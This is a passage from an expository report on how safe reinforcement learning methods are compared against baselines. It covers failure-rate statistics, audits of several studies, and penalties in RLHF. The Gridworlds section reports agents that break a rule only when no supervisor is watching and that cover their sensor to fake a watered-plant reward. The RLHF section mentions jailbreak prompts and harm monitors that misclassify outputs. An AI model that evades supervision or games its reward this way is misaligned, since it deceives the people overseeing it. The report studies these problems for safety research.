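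At the corner, the frontier of a penalty agent that can't test is a straight line from 6 points at a 0% collision rate to 9 points at 10%. The new method earns 8.1 points at 0%, which is 2.1 more than this baseline, and the baseline would have to collide at 7% of corners to earn as much. When the penalty agent can test, its line starts at 8.1 points at 0%, so the new method lies on the baseline's frontier and offers no improvement.

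Researchers who can't measure a full frontier can adjust each method until the failure rates match, then compare rewards. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tried this by giving each method a different safety threshold, but the rates matched only loosely. On one task, RRL never failed in testing and earned 7.5 points, DEA-RRL failed in 1.8% of episodes and earned 20.8, and WCSAC failed in 6.9% and earned 19.0. DEA-RRL beats WCSAC on both measures here, but whether it beats RRL depends on what it would earn with a stricter threshold. On another task, the researchers varied the threshold for both RRL and DEA-RRL. At equal thresholds, DEA-RRL was about as safe as RRL and earned far more, which is better evidence than any single pair of results.

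A frontier should also cover the failure rates that designers would accept. If nobody would deploy a car that collides at more than 0.1% of corners, it doesn't matter which method performs better at 5%.

### How many clean trials are enough

Matching failure rates is difficult when failures are rare. Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, independently of the other episodes. It then gets through n episodes without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

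$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 episodes without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Supporting a claim that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 episodes without a failure. If one of n episodes fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs about 4,700 episodes.

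Comparing two methods is harder still. Suppose the new method never fails in 1,000 episodes and the baseline fails three times. If the two were equally safe, each failure would be equally likely to come from either, so all three would come from the baseline one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that the new method is safer.

Tuning makes luck more likely to affect the results. If a researcher tries 20 settings for 1,000 episodes each, and all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, about seven will show no failures. A researcher who publishes the best-scoring of those seven will report a perfect safety record for a policy that fails once in 1,000 episodes. Testing the chosen policy again on fresh episodes avoids this error.

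The rule also applies to training runs. If ten seeds all produce safe policies, the chance that the next run produces an unsafe one could still be as high as 26%. (The approximation 3/n gives 30% because it is less accurate for small n.) A team that plans to deploy one policy can test it as much as it likes, but a claim about the training method needs many more seeds than researchers normally run.

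### Failures that ordinary testing misses

Ordinary testing can take more episodes than training. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). The median agent fell once in about 110,000 episodes. By the calculation above, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, compared with about 300,000 episodes for training. Anyone who tested the agent for 10,000 episodes would probably have concluded that it never fell.

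The researchers found falls much faster by training a network to predict how likely an agent is to fall from a given starting pose. They trained it using falls from early in the agents' training, when falls are more common. Their search draws many ordinary starting poses, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent falls. This took 33 episodes for the median agent. In a driving simulator, the median number of episodes before a crash dropped from 1,000 to 5.

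Rerunning the situations in which the agent had failed during training was simpler and often worked well too. But one of the five humanoids had learned to handle all of those situations while still falling in others, so rerunning them revealed no failures.

A fair comparison needs to measure how often failures happen, as well as find them. To estimate this rate, Uesato and colleagues corrected for the search picking dangerous poses more often than ordinary testing does. If the search picks a pose 100 times as often, a fall from that pose counts as one hundredth of a fall. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for ordinary testing.

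This is directly useful for comparisons. The team looked for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. In ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among them. The corrected search identified a version over three times as reliable as the one ordinary testing would pick.

The search works only if the final agent fails in roughly the same situations as its earlier versions. Testers must also be able to choose the starting conditions. Both methods need an equally thorough search. Otherwise, the one that testers examined more closely will look more dangerous.

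### An audit of PS2-RL

Random episodes are still a normal way to test safety methods. Yun and colleagues used them in 2026 to test PS2-RL, which combines a learned backup policy with a protective layer, although they also have a mathematical proof of safety. Their study is a good one to audit because it describes its baselines in unusual detail.

The PS2-RL comparison meets many of the conditions for fairness. PS2-RL and its seven baselines used the same tasks, rewards, rules for choosing starting states and ten seeds. The baselines also used PS2-RL's network sizes and training settings wherever these applied. On the quadrotor task, the penalty agents began from an ordinary tracking policy, as PS2-RL did, so they didn't have to learn to fly from scratch.

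Three of the baselines could use the equations of motion to protect the robot, as PS2-RL does. CBF-RL used a hand-built safety filter, and the researchers searched 12 combinations of its settings, with and without the quadrotor's head start. Model Predictive Shielding (MPS) switches to a learned recovery policy when the next state would be too dangerous. It could look further ahead than PS2-RL (40 steps versus 20 on the wheeled robot, and 106 versus 100 on the quadrotor). The third baseline was PS2-RL with a hand-designed backup.

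The quadrotor had to fly a vertical loop with a radius of 1.5 metres under a ceiling half a metre below the top of the loop. Each method had ten policies, and each policy flew 1,000 test episodes.

| Method | Typical position error | Safe episodes | Safe episodes, worst seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty agent, λ = 1 | 1.00 m | 47.3% | 0% |
| Penalty agent, λ = 1,000 | 1.14 m | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Lagrangian agent | 1.94 m | 58.6% | 0% |
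| Constrained Policy Optimization | 10.62 m | 70.0% | 0% |
| CBF-RL | 3.71 m | 100% | 100% |
| MPS | 1.99 m | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 1.34 m | 100% | 100% |
| PS2-RL | 0.59 m | 100% | 100% |

The comparison with the hand-designed backup is the most convincing, because the second phase of training was the same for both versions. The learned backup could save the drone from 69% of the tested states near the ceiling, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one, and being able to recover from more states cut the position error by more than half. When the researchers attached the protective layer only after training, instead of training with it in place, the drone was still safe in every episode but tracked the loop 41–45% less accurately.

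The comparison with penalty agents is weaker, because the study reports only two penalty weights, 1 and 1,000. The gap between them matters in the wheeled-robot task, where the path ran up to 0.7 metres outside the lane. The task reward deducted 50 × (error / 1.8)² points per step for sideways error, so a robot that stayed at the edge of the lane lost about 7.6 points per step where the path was furthest outside. Each step outside the lane deducted λ points, where λ is the penalty weight. A weight of 1 was therefore far too small to keep the robot in its lane, and 1,000 was over 130 times what this estimate requires. The estimate ignores how quickly the robot can turn, so the real threshold may be higher than 8, but is probably much closer to 8 than to 1,000.

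The excess seems to have mattered a lot, even though in theory every λ above the threshold favours the same policy. PS2-RL's policy never left the lane, and it tracked the path's position, speed and heading more closely than the high-penalty agent did, so it would almost certainly have scored better on that agent's own reward. This means that the high-penalty agent had not found the best policy available to it. One likely reason is that every accidental step out of the lane during training took 1,000 points off its reward, which taught it to stay well away from the edge. A penalty of 10 or 30 would have taken off far less for each mistake, but the study doesn't appear to have included one.

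The quadrotor results depend less on the missing penalty weights. The position error was at least 1 metre at both ends of the range, so an intermediate weight would have had to produce an error about 40% lower than at either end to match PS2-RL.

Training budgets also differed. PS2-RL used 3 million steps to learn the wheeled robot's backup and another 1 million to learn the task. The penalty agents used the same settings as the second phase, so they appear to have trained for only 1 million steps. On the quadrotor, the two phases took 5 million and 1.5 million steps. To choose between saved versions of each policy, the researchers used ten test episodes, which can easily miss a failure rate of one in five. Testing so few episodes matters little for a method with a proof of safety, but it could have left the penalty and Lagrangian agents with unnecessarily dangerous policies.

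Some baselines also failed to learn the task. A wheeled robot that ignored the path and drove straight down the middle of its lane would always be safe and have a typical sideways error of about 1.77 metres. CBF-RL's error was 1.75 metres and Constrained Policy Optimization's was 2.51, so beating them proves little. Even a robot that could turn instantly would have an error of about 0.35 metres if it stayed in the lane. PS2-RL's error of 0.53 metres is close to that limit, which is more impressive than its lead over the weaker baselines.

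The largest omission is a controller that doesn't learn. PS2-RL's guarantee assumes that the designers know the robot's equations of motion and that nothing random disturbs it, and the tests met both assumptions. The uncertainty set then contains a single model, so the worst-case robust controller is the best safe plan for that model. Model predictive control could search for such a plan directly. All seven baselines involve reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether these tasks needed learning. Path following is a well-studied problem, so alternatives without learning were available.

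### A penalty baseline that collapsed

In a second 2026 study, *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues searched more penalty settings than PS2-RL's researchers did, but used fewer seeds. They simulated eight vehicles that broadcast messages near an intersection. Every 10 milliseconds, each vehicle picks one of 14 radio channels and one of three power levels. Two vehicles on the same channel can't receive each other's messages, and they may interfere with each other's messages to the rest. The failures are undelivered messages, especially between vehicles that may be about to collide.

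The new method adjusts its penalties during training, as a Lagrangian method does. Its main baseline is a fixed-penalty version with the same network and observations. The researchers tried four sets of penalty weights for 250 episodes on one development seed, then used the best set to train for 500 episodes on five other seeds. Keeping the development seed separate was good practice because it prevented them from choosing weights that happened to suit the test seeds. But with only one development seed, they couldn't tell whether a setting was good or just lucky, and four trials barely explore the possible combinations of the five weights in each set.

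The fixed-penalty agents delivered none of their messages, while the new method delivered 66%. This gap is poor evidence against fixed penalties. A vehicle that picked its channel at random would have it to itself about 60% of the time, so a delivery rate of zero means that training had gone badly wrong.

Other evidence in the paper suggests that the fixed weights were not the main cause. The new method includes a term that directly discourages neighbouring vehicles from choosing the same channel. When the researchers removed that term but kept the adjustable penalties, all five policies put every vehicle on one channel and delivery again fell to zero. The fixed-penalty version penalised such conflicts only through its reward, which gives the policy a much less direct signal. The paper describes the adjustable penalties as the only difference in learning, but the two methods also differ in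 how they discourage channel conflicts.

The paper's other three baselines also used fixed penalties, with different network designs and 2,000 training episodes. They delivered between 56% and 81% of their messages, compared with 75% for the new method after the same amount of training. Fixed penalties can therefore work on this task, though the agent that delivered 81% scored lower than the new method on the communication task's reward.

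Peng and colleagues also tested every policy with a filter that reassigns conflicting channels before the vehicles transmit. With the filter, the fixed-penalty version delivered 91.7% of messages and the new method 92.2%. The filter changed 68% of the fixed-penalty version's channel choices and 46% of the new method's. Readers need both the filtered and unfiltered results, because the first alone would hide that the baseline had learned nothing useful, and the second alone would greatly exaggerate the difference between the two complete systems, which include the filter.

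## When the problem is new and alternatives are few

Path following is an old problem, so Yun and colleagues could have added an existing conventional controller to their comparison. Researchers who propose a new problem often have no existing method to include.

Suppose the driver at the corner practises in a simulator only with narrow cars, then has ten corners on a real road to get used to an unfamiliar car. Every collision on the road counts. None of the standard methods fits this problem as it stands. A reward-penalty agent learns from its collisions, so it would have to crash on the road before it learned anything from the penalty about the new car. A Lagrangian method adjusts λ using a measured collision rate, and ten corners are too few to measure one. A worst-case robust controller needs a range of car widths, which nobody has specified.

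Researchers can adapt all of these methods, but the choices they make in doing so affect the result. The penalty agent could stop learning when it leaves the simulator or keep learning on the road. The robust controller could allow for the car widths in the simulator or for much wider cars. The people who make these choices are usually the ones who developed the new method. They know far more about what their own method needs than about what the baselines need, and they have little reason to spend weeks fixing a baseline that doesn't work at first.

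### Pretraining and adaptation

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues introduced one such problem, safety-critical adaptation, and a method for it called CARL (Cautious Adaptation in RL).

In the pretraining phase, the agent practises in many source environments that differ in some hidden property, such as the width of the car. In three of the four tasks, failures during pretraining don't end the episode. In the adaptation phase, the agent moves to a single target environment, where a failure ends the episode at once. The target usually lies outside the range the agent practised on.

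CARL builds on PETS, a form of model predictive control that trains several neural networks to predict what each action will do. To choose an action, PETS samples hundreds of short action sequences, predicts many possible outcomes for each one, and scores the sequence by its average predicted reward. It then refines the search around the best sequences.

The agent never observes the hidden property, so after pretraining, its predictions for one action sequence cover the outcomes possible in different cars. CARL uses this spread in the target environment by replacing the average reward with a more cautious score. It also keeps retraining its networks on what happens there, and the spread narrows as they learn about the new car.

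### Two cautious scores

One of CARL's two versions, CARL (Reward), averages only the worst outcomes it predicts for each action sequence. A setting γ, between 0 and 100, determines how many outcomes it ignores. With γ = 0 it behaves like PETS, and with γ close to 100 it considers only the worst prediction. Zhang and colleagues chose γ = 50, so their agent averaged the worse half of the predicted outcomes.

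This is the CVaR rule applied to a learned model's predictions. At the corner, the worse half of tight turns average 8 points, so an agent with γ = 50 still takes the tight turn and hits the wall when the car is wide. It switches to the wide turn only when γ exceeds 75.

CARL (State) keeps the average reward R(A) of an action sequence A, but subtracts a penalty for predicted failures:

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A)$$

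To calculate g(A), each network estimates the probability of failure at each step of the sequence. A network votes against a step if its estimate is above a threshold β, which Zhang and colleagues set to 0.5. g(A) is the share of networks voting against each step, summed over all steps.

The paper's appendix gives λ as 10,000 times the number of networks, so each vote subtracts 10,000 points. The bonus for reaching the goal in the driving task is 100 points, so the planner looks for sequences with the fewest predicted failures and uses reward mainly to choose among those.

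The threshold β can matter more than the penalty λ. Suppose five networks all correctly estimate that 10% of tight turns at the corner end in a collision. If β is 0.5, no network votes, so g is zero and the driver takes the tight turn no matter how large λ is. If β were 0.05, all five would vote and the tight turn would lose 50,000 points. CARL is meant for a different situation, where an unfamiliar car makes the networks disagree. If two of the five put the chance of a collision above 0.5, the tight turn loses 20,000 points and the driver turns wide.

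### Four tasks and three rivals

The target environments ranged from familiar to very unfamiliar in three of the tasks, and the fourth had just one unfamiliar target. The table gives the most extreme target for each task, with lengths, widths and sizes in the simulators' own units.

| Task | Hidden property | Pretraining | Most extreme target | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | Pole drops below the cart, or cart leaves its rail |
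| Turning right at a corner | Car width | 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | Car touches the edge of the road |
| Running (half-cheetah) | Which joint is disabled | Other joints | Front foot | Head touches the floor |
| Rotating two balls in a robot hand | Ball size | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Hand drops a ball |

Zhang and colleagues compared CARL with three other methods. The first was meta-learning, which trains a policy so that a few more updates adapt it to a new environment. The second was robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second agent disturbs the first during training. The third was PETS itself, with the same pretraining and retraining in the target environment as CARL but no caution. PETS could not learn the ball task, so for that task the researchers built both CARL and the uncautious planner on another planning method, PDDM.

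| Method | Pretraining episodes compared with CARL | Tasks with results |
|---|---|---|
| Uncautious planner | Same | All four |
| RARL | 2 times and 20 times | Pole, driving, running |
| Meta-learning | 1,500 times | Pole, running |

The extra episodes were a sensible concession, because RARL and meta-learning don't build a model of the environment and so learn more slowly. CARL had about 50 pretraining episodes on the pole task, which means meta-learning had about 75,000.

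The last column has gaps because some methods failed to train. Meta-learning was unstable on the driving and ball tasks, and RARL never learned to handle the balls. Zhang and colleagues disclose these failures, but readers can't tell whether the methods were unsuitable or just needed different settings, so the missing results shouldn't be counted as wins for CARL. Without those results, the only comparison on the ball task, which requires controlling a hand with 24 degrees of freedom, is with the uncautious planner. That planner is CARL with the caution removed, so the comparison is an ablation and the task has no independent baseline.

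### What CARL achieved

On three of the tasks, each method had ten episodes in the target environment. The researchers repeated this with ten seeds and reported the number of failures and each method's best reward in any episode. A driver who crashes nine times and completes the turn once can have the same best reward as one who completes it every time, so readers need both numbers to compare the methods.

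CARL (State) did best in the most unfamiliar environments. With the widest car, it was the only method that completed the turn, while the others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode. It dropped fewer balls than the uncautious planner at all six ball sizes and earned more reward at five of them. In familiar environments, where there was less need for caution, it scored slightly worse than the other methods on the driving and pole tasks.

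On the running task, CARL (State) reached a reward of about 1,400 and had the fewest failures. The uncautious planner and RARL with 20 times the pretraining both came close to 1,200, but RARL failed in every episode. CARL (Reward) reached only 750, so avoiding low rewards was evidently a poor substitute for avoiding falls on this task.

At pole lengths of 1.5 and above, nearly every method, including CARL, failed in nearly every episode. CARL earned a higher reward because it kept the pole up longer before it fell. That is useful if the reward matters, but CARL didn't solve these cases for an engineer who wants no failures in the target environment.

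RARL is the most interesting comparison. With twice CARL's pretraining, it was generally poor at the driving and pole tasks. With 20 times as much, it was competitive with both versions of CARL and fell behind only in the most unfamiliar environments. That is still only about 1,000 episodes on the pole task and 2,000 on the driving task. Since failures in the source environments are harmless, more practice would have required only more computing time. The results are good evidence that CARL needs far less practice than RARL, but RARL might still match CARL if given 200 times CARL's pretraining.

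### What a penalty agent would have added

Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a separate penalty agent. The paper mentions that failures during pretraining reduced the agent's reward on the first three tasks, but it doesn't report the size of the penalty or test different values.

CARL (State) is close to a penalty agent. If the designers of the uncautious planner had subtracted λ from the reward for each failure, the planner would have scored an action sequence by its predicted task reward minus λ times the predicted number of failures. CARL (State) uses almost the same formula, but it counts votes instead of averaging probabilities. It also applies its penalty only during adaptation, so the agent can fail freely in pretraining and learn from it. The appendix derives the score from a limit on failures, using the same reasoning that leads to Lagrangian methods.

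The gap between CARL (State) and the uncautious planner therefore mostly measures the value of penalising predicted failures. Comparing CARL with a planner that had an ordinary penalty in both phases would have shown whether the votes and the late start add anything. That baseline would have needed one extra term in the reward and runs with a few values of λ.

The ball task comes closest to this comparison. Its reward already included a large deduction for dropping a ball, so the uncautious planner was also trying to avoid drops. CARL (State) still dropped fewer balls, either because its networks predicted drops better than the reward calculation did or because its penalty was larger. The experiment can't separate these explanations. CARL (Reward), which had the same deduction and was pessimistic about it, dropped more balls than the uncautious planner, which suggests that pessimism about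 reward did not help.

A second kind of penalty agent would have tested whether the planner was necessary. An ordinary learner could practise on cars of random widths, with a penalty for touching the edge. A short memory would let it work out how a new car behaves from its first few movements. If this agent had matched CARL, prediction and planning would have been unnecessary on that task.

### What a robust controller would have added

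RARL took the place of a robust controller in the comparison, but it trains agents for a different kind of robustness. In the driving task, its adversary disturbed the motors, while the target environment changed the car's width. In the pole task, the adversary pushed the pole but didn't lengthen it. An agent can learn to withstand these disturbances without being ready for a wider car or a longer pole.

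The uncertainty set for a proper robust controller is hard to choose here. Pretraining used widths from 0.05 to 0.1. A controller designed for that range has the same information as CARL but offers no guarantee at 0.2, while one designed for widths up to 0.2 has information that CARL lacked. The most useful experiment would include both, the first as a fair comparison and the second to show how well a controller could do if its designer knew the wider range in advance.

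The second controller would also have shown whether the hardest pole tasks were possible. When nearly every method fails in nearly every episode, the cause may be bad methods or an impossible task. Classical controllers for balancing a pole are easy to obtain, and Yuan and colleagues found that theirs were less affected by changes in pole length than learned agents were.

In an earlier version of the work, Zhang and colleagues had a method closer to a robust controller, which they called a "simple maximin policy". It chose the action with the best worst-case forecast. Setting γ near 100 in CARL (Reward) would have recreated something similar with no new code. It would have had no guarantee, because the worst of a few dozen predictions from a learned model can miss a real danger, but it would have shown how much reward an agent loses by being fully cautious.

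### A similar problem with more baselines

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) studied a similar problem in the same year and included more safety methods. Its agents first trained where failures were tolerable and then learned a harder task with as few failures as possible. One agent crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits. A four-legged robot that had learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second had to reach 0.4, and a robot hand that could give a cube a quarter turn had to turn it further.

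The SQRL method trains a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability that an action will eventually lead to a failure. The agent discards actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold and picks from the rest. If every action exceeds the threshold, it takes the one with the lowest estimate.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with four earlier safety methods, and gave all of them the same pretraining and later training:

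- a method that maximises predicted worst-case performance
- a method that subtracts estimated risk from the agent's objective
- Constrained Policy Optimization
- a method that makes cautious value estimates using several networks

The first two are learned methods related to this report's main baselines. The risk-subtracting agent started from SQRL's pretrained policy and used SQRL's safety critic, so any difference between that agent and SQRL should come mainly from how they use the risk estimate rather than from its quality.

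The researchers also ran SAC, the learning algorithm SQRL builds on, without a safety critic. On the bridge task, SQRL fell in only 1% of cases while learning. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and roughly three times as often with SAC. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but SAC performed the task better, which the paper attributes to SQRL's overcaution. An engineer would want to know how well SAC could perform at SQRL's failure rate, which a single result for each method doesn't show.

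More baselines were possible partly because this problem is closer to ordinary training. The walking robot had 500,000 steps, or at least 1,000 episodes, to learn its new speed, while CARL's driver had ten episodes. Existing algorithms can continue learning for 500,000 steps, but most would have barely started learning after ten episodes.

The extra episodes also make the problem less strict. If 5% of 1,000 episodes end in a fall, the robot falls 50 times before it has learned to walk faster, which would be a lot for an expensive machine.

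Srinivasan and colleagues tuned SQRL's safety settings during pretraining, because trying bad settings in the target would have caused the failures they wanted to prevent. Any baseline in this kind of problem should be tuned during pretraining too, including a penalty agent's λ. The λ that works best in pretraining may be wrong for the target, as happened when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues moved from one drone flight to another. That is a real weakness of the method, and the comparison should reveal it.

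### Showing that a problem exists

Papers that introduce problems without claiming to solve them need much less from their baselines. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents small grid environments that illustrate eight safety problems. Each environment has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that describes what the designers want. This function differs from the agent's reward in four of the environments and matches it in the other four.

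In one environment, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor is present. The designers want it to take the long way round every time. In another, the agent earns reward for tomato plants that look watered, and it can make every plant look watered by putting a bucket over its head. In a third, the bridge over a lava lake shifts by one square after training.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both took the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, and both used the bucket. When the bridge moved, they sometimes walked into the lava. On an island where touching water broke the robot, both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training.

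Neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling most of these problems, and the researchers expected both to fail. The algorithms were still acceptable baselines, because the researchers only needed to show that ordinary training leaves the problems unsolved. Beating the same two agents would be very weak evidence for a new safety method, which could do so just by accounting for safety at all.

The purpose of a comparison also affects how researchers may handle their data. Leike and colleagues trained each agent with 20 seeds and removed the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was sometimes unstable. This was harmless because they aimed to demonstrate a problem, and the agents misbehaved even in their better runs. But removing a new method's worst runs would be a serious error in a paper that claims the method is safe, because those runs are the most likely to contain failures.

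A penalty agent would have been informative in some of these environments but not in others. On the island, the agent receives its distance from the water at every step, so a designer could easily penalise getting close. The supervisor environment already has a penalty, and the agents learned exactly when it applied. Increasing the penalty from 30 to 3,000 would have no effect when the supervisor is absent.

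Leike and colleagues also warn that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. An agent that passed all eight tests would have shown only that it avoids these particular mistakes on grids no larger than 10×10.

### How much to ask of a new problem

In the CARL paper, Zhang and colleagues both proposed a problem and said that their method handled it better than the alternatives. *Learning to Be Cautious* similarly presents both a series of tasks in which the cautious choice becomes less and less obvious and an algorithm that learns to make that choice.

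Strict demands for baselines can discourage work on new problems. Someone who notices a neglected danger may have a clear example of it but no rival methods to test. If reviewers insist on five carefully tuned baselines, the example may never be published, and other researchers can't build better methods for a problem they haven't heard of. NeurIPS (2019), a machine-learning conference, took the more lenient side in a published decision. One reviewer had asked for a comparison with a robust policy trained on varied tasks. The conference mentioned the request and agreed that the evaluation could be more thorough, but called the idea novel and "ready to be 'put out there'".

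The opposing worry is that readers remember the claim and forget the comparisons behind it. In its abstract, CARL reports better results than "strong RL adaptation baselines". Someone who reads only the abstract will not learn that two of the three baselines have no results on the ball task, or that the third is CARL without its caution. Weak baselines can also persist, because the next paper on the problem may reuse them.

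Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict less than they seem to, because some baselines take far more work than others. Adding a failure penalty to a planner that already works takes an afternoon of programming and some computing time, while designing a robust controller for a hand with 24 degrees of freedom could be a research project in itself. The newness of a problem is therefore a good reason to leave out the robust controller, but a poor reason to leave out the failure penalty. A paper without the robust controller can still report its results, as long as it describes its method as "better than an uncautious planner" and not "better than existing methods".

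### Ablations and informed agents

When there are no other methods to compare against, an ablation is usually the easiest substitute. In an especially clean example, Zhang and colleagues ran the same trained networks with and without the penalty for predicted failures, starting from the same moment in an episode. The driver went more slowly and took a wider turn with the penalty, but clipped the corner without it. Because nothing else differed, the penalty must have caused the change.

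Another substitute is an agent that knows the hidden property. *Robots Learning to Move like Animals*, as described in the Alignment Newsletter, uses a related idea. Training in varied simulations normally produces one policy that must handle every possible level of friction. The robot's designers instead gave the policy a compressed description of the hidden conditions, so it could act differently in each. On the real robot, they searched for the description that worked best, which took about eight minutes of data. In a safety-critical setting, this search would be risky because a wrong description could make the robot fall.

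An informed agent is a baseline that needs no search, because the researchers tell it the answer. Its score shows how much an agent could gain by learning about the target. In the corner example, a driver who knows the car's width averages 3.6 points more than one who always turns wide, and a driver who tests first gains 2.1 of those points, or about 58%.

Such a figure is meaningful even if no rival method exists. If the informed agent scored no better than the cautious one, the hidden property wouldn't matter and the task would be a poor test of adaptation.

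For CARL's tasks, giving the agent the width might not be enough, because networks trained only on widths up to 0.1 could predict badly at 0.2 even with the correct input. The target environment is also a simulation, so it would be more reliable to train the informed agent there and ignore its failures. Its score would still be an estimate rather than a strict upper limit, since the agent might not find the best policy.

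### An always-cautious policy

Always turning wide is a fixed policy, and researchers can usually find a similar one for a new problem. In the driving task, it could be a slow, wide turn that leaves room to spare in the source environments. A car of width 0.2 extends 0.05 further on each side than the widest car in pretraining, so a turn that clears the edges by more than 0.05 in the narrower car might still work if the wider car steers similarly. If it did, a learned policy would have to be faster to be worth using.

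A cautious policy isn't necessarily safe or useful, though. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the voting threshold β to 0.25, CARL's driver often failed to make the turn and occasionally hit a different edge of the road that it hadn't encountered in training. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that does nothing is safe in their environments but can score below an unsafe agent that reaches the goal. An always-cautious baseline should therefore be the best policy that finishes the task safely, rather than simply the most cautious one.

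### Re-tests by other people

Other researchers can fill some of the gaps later if they have the code. Zhang and colleagues released theirs in a repository named *Cautious Adaptation for RL in Safety-Critical Settings*, and a student used it to re-test the pole task in *caution params*. According to CARL-blog, the re-test was part of a course at TU Berlin in winter 2022–23. The student varied γ in CARL (Reward) and tried the original penalty, half of it and double it in CARL (State).

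With a pole of length 1, every version eventually earned over 190 points in a 200-step episode. CARL (State) failed at most once, and never with the doubled penalty. At length 1.5, only CARL (Reward) with γ = 70 passed 190 points, and the next best version reached about 123. CARL (Reward) with γ = 70 was also the only version to avoid failure in any round, and only in the last. At length 2, every version failed in every round. This agrees with the original finding that CARL delays failures with very long poles but rarely prevents them.

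Each setting had a single run, so the differences between settings are weak evidence. CARL (State) should also have chosen nearly the same plans at all three settings. The program averaged its penalty over 20 predicted outcomes, so one predicted failure took 500 points off a plan's score, or 250 with the halved penalty, while a plan covers 25 steps and earns only about 25 points. The difference of one failure between settings may well have been chance. Testing penalties of 10 or 100 would have shown more about how caution trades off against reward.

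Newer methods provide the alternatives that CARL lacked. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2021), one of whom also worked on CARL, developed a planner that adjusts its safety penalty during training using the costs it actually incurs. *Safe Deep Policy Adaptation* (2024) combines learning with control methods so that a robot can adapt safely to changing conditions. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) restrict how far a policy may change while it learns a new task, which guarantees that it stays safe on the old one. In their small grid worlds, baselines that only discouraged large changes stopped satisfying their safety constraints. Their guarantee covers the source task, whereas CARL was designed to prevent failures in the target task, so comparing the two would again require adapting one method to the other's problem.

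## The same baselines for language models

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt, its response is the action, and a program's score for that response is the reward. For a coding task, the program can run tests. For conversation, the program is usually a reward model, a network trained on human rankings to predict which responses people prefer. Training with such a reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

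A failure is now an output that the designers never want, such as instructions for a crime or a program that cheats on its tests. No sensor detects these as reliably as it would detect a collision, so the penalty has to come from a monitor, a second program that scores how bad the output looks:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, m(x,y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and m is the monitor's score.

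### Penalties for harmful answers

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared fixed penalties with a Lagrangian method. The researchers asked people to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. The cost is positive for a harmful response and negative for a harmless one. They then trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, to earn reward while keeping its average cost within a limit.

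The baseline subtracted a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, with seven weights tested from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but the Lagrangian method still improved the model more, as judged by GPT-4.

That is a wide search, but the baseline was at a disadvantage. The cost is negative for harmless responses, so subtracting it rewards the model for making a safe answer even safer. The walking robot's fixed penalty had a similar problem because it penalized tilts that posed no danger. The Lagrangian method creates the same incentive but lowers λ once the model is within its limit. A baseline that penalized only costs above zero would have shown how much of the gain came from adjusting the penalty.

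The paper's best-known result is that the share of responses human labellers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over three rounds of training. The first figure is for Alpaca-7B before any of this training, so we can't infer from the fall what three rounds with a fixed penalty would have achieved.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, went back to a fixed weight but charged only for the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

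$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ J_c(\pi)-d\big)$$

J_r and J_c are the policy's average reward and cost. At the corner with a 5% limit, the coin-tossing driver is the single best policy for any λ above 30. Collisions up to the limit add no penalty, and those beyond it add a penalty larger than the gain from the tight turn.

Human judges compared the new model with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. The gap was much larger on 120 jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safety training. The new model gave 14 unsafe responses and the Safe RLHF model gave 98. However, the paper's own cost model produced those counts, and it had also supplied the new model's penalty. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty formula together, so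 neither result shows that a fixed penalty beats an adjustable one.

Other successors keep the adjustable penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images as well as text, and *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each of several safety requirements its own λ. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its weights. All of these methods still rely on a learned harm score, which can be wrong.

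### When the monitor is wrong

Dai and colleagues' cost model classified 96% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. Pandit and colleagues later found much larger errors when they applied a Safe RLHF cost model to 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model. The cost model marked only 94 responses as safe. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed with 714 of those.

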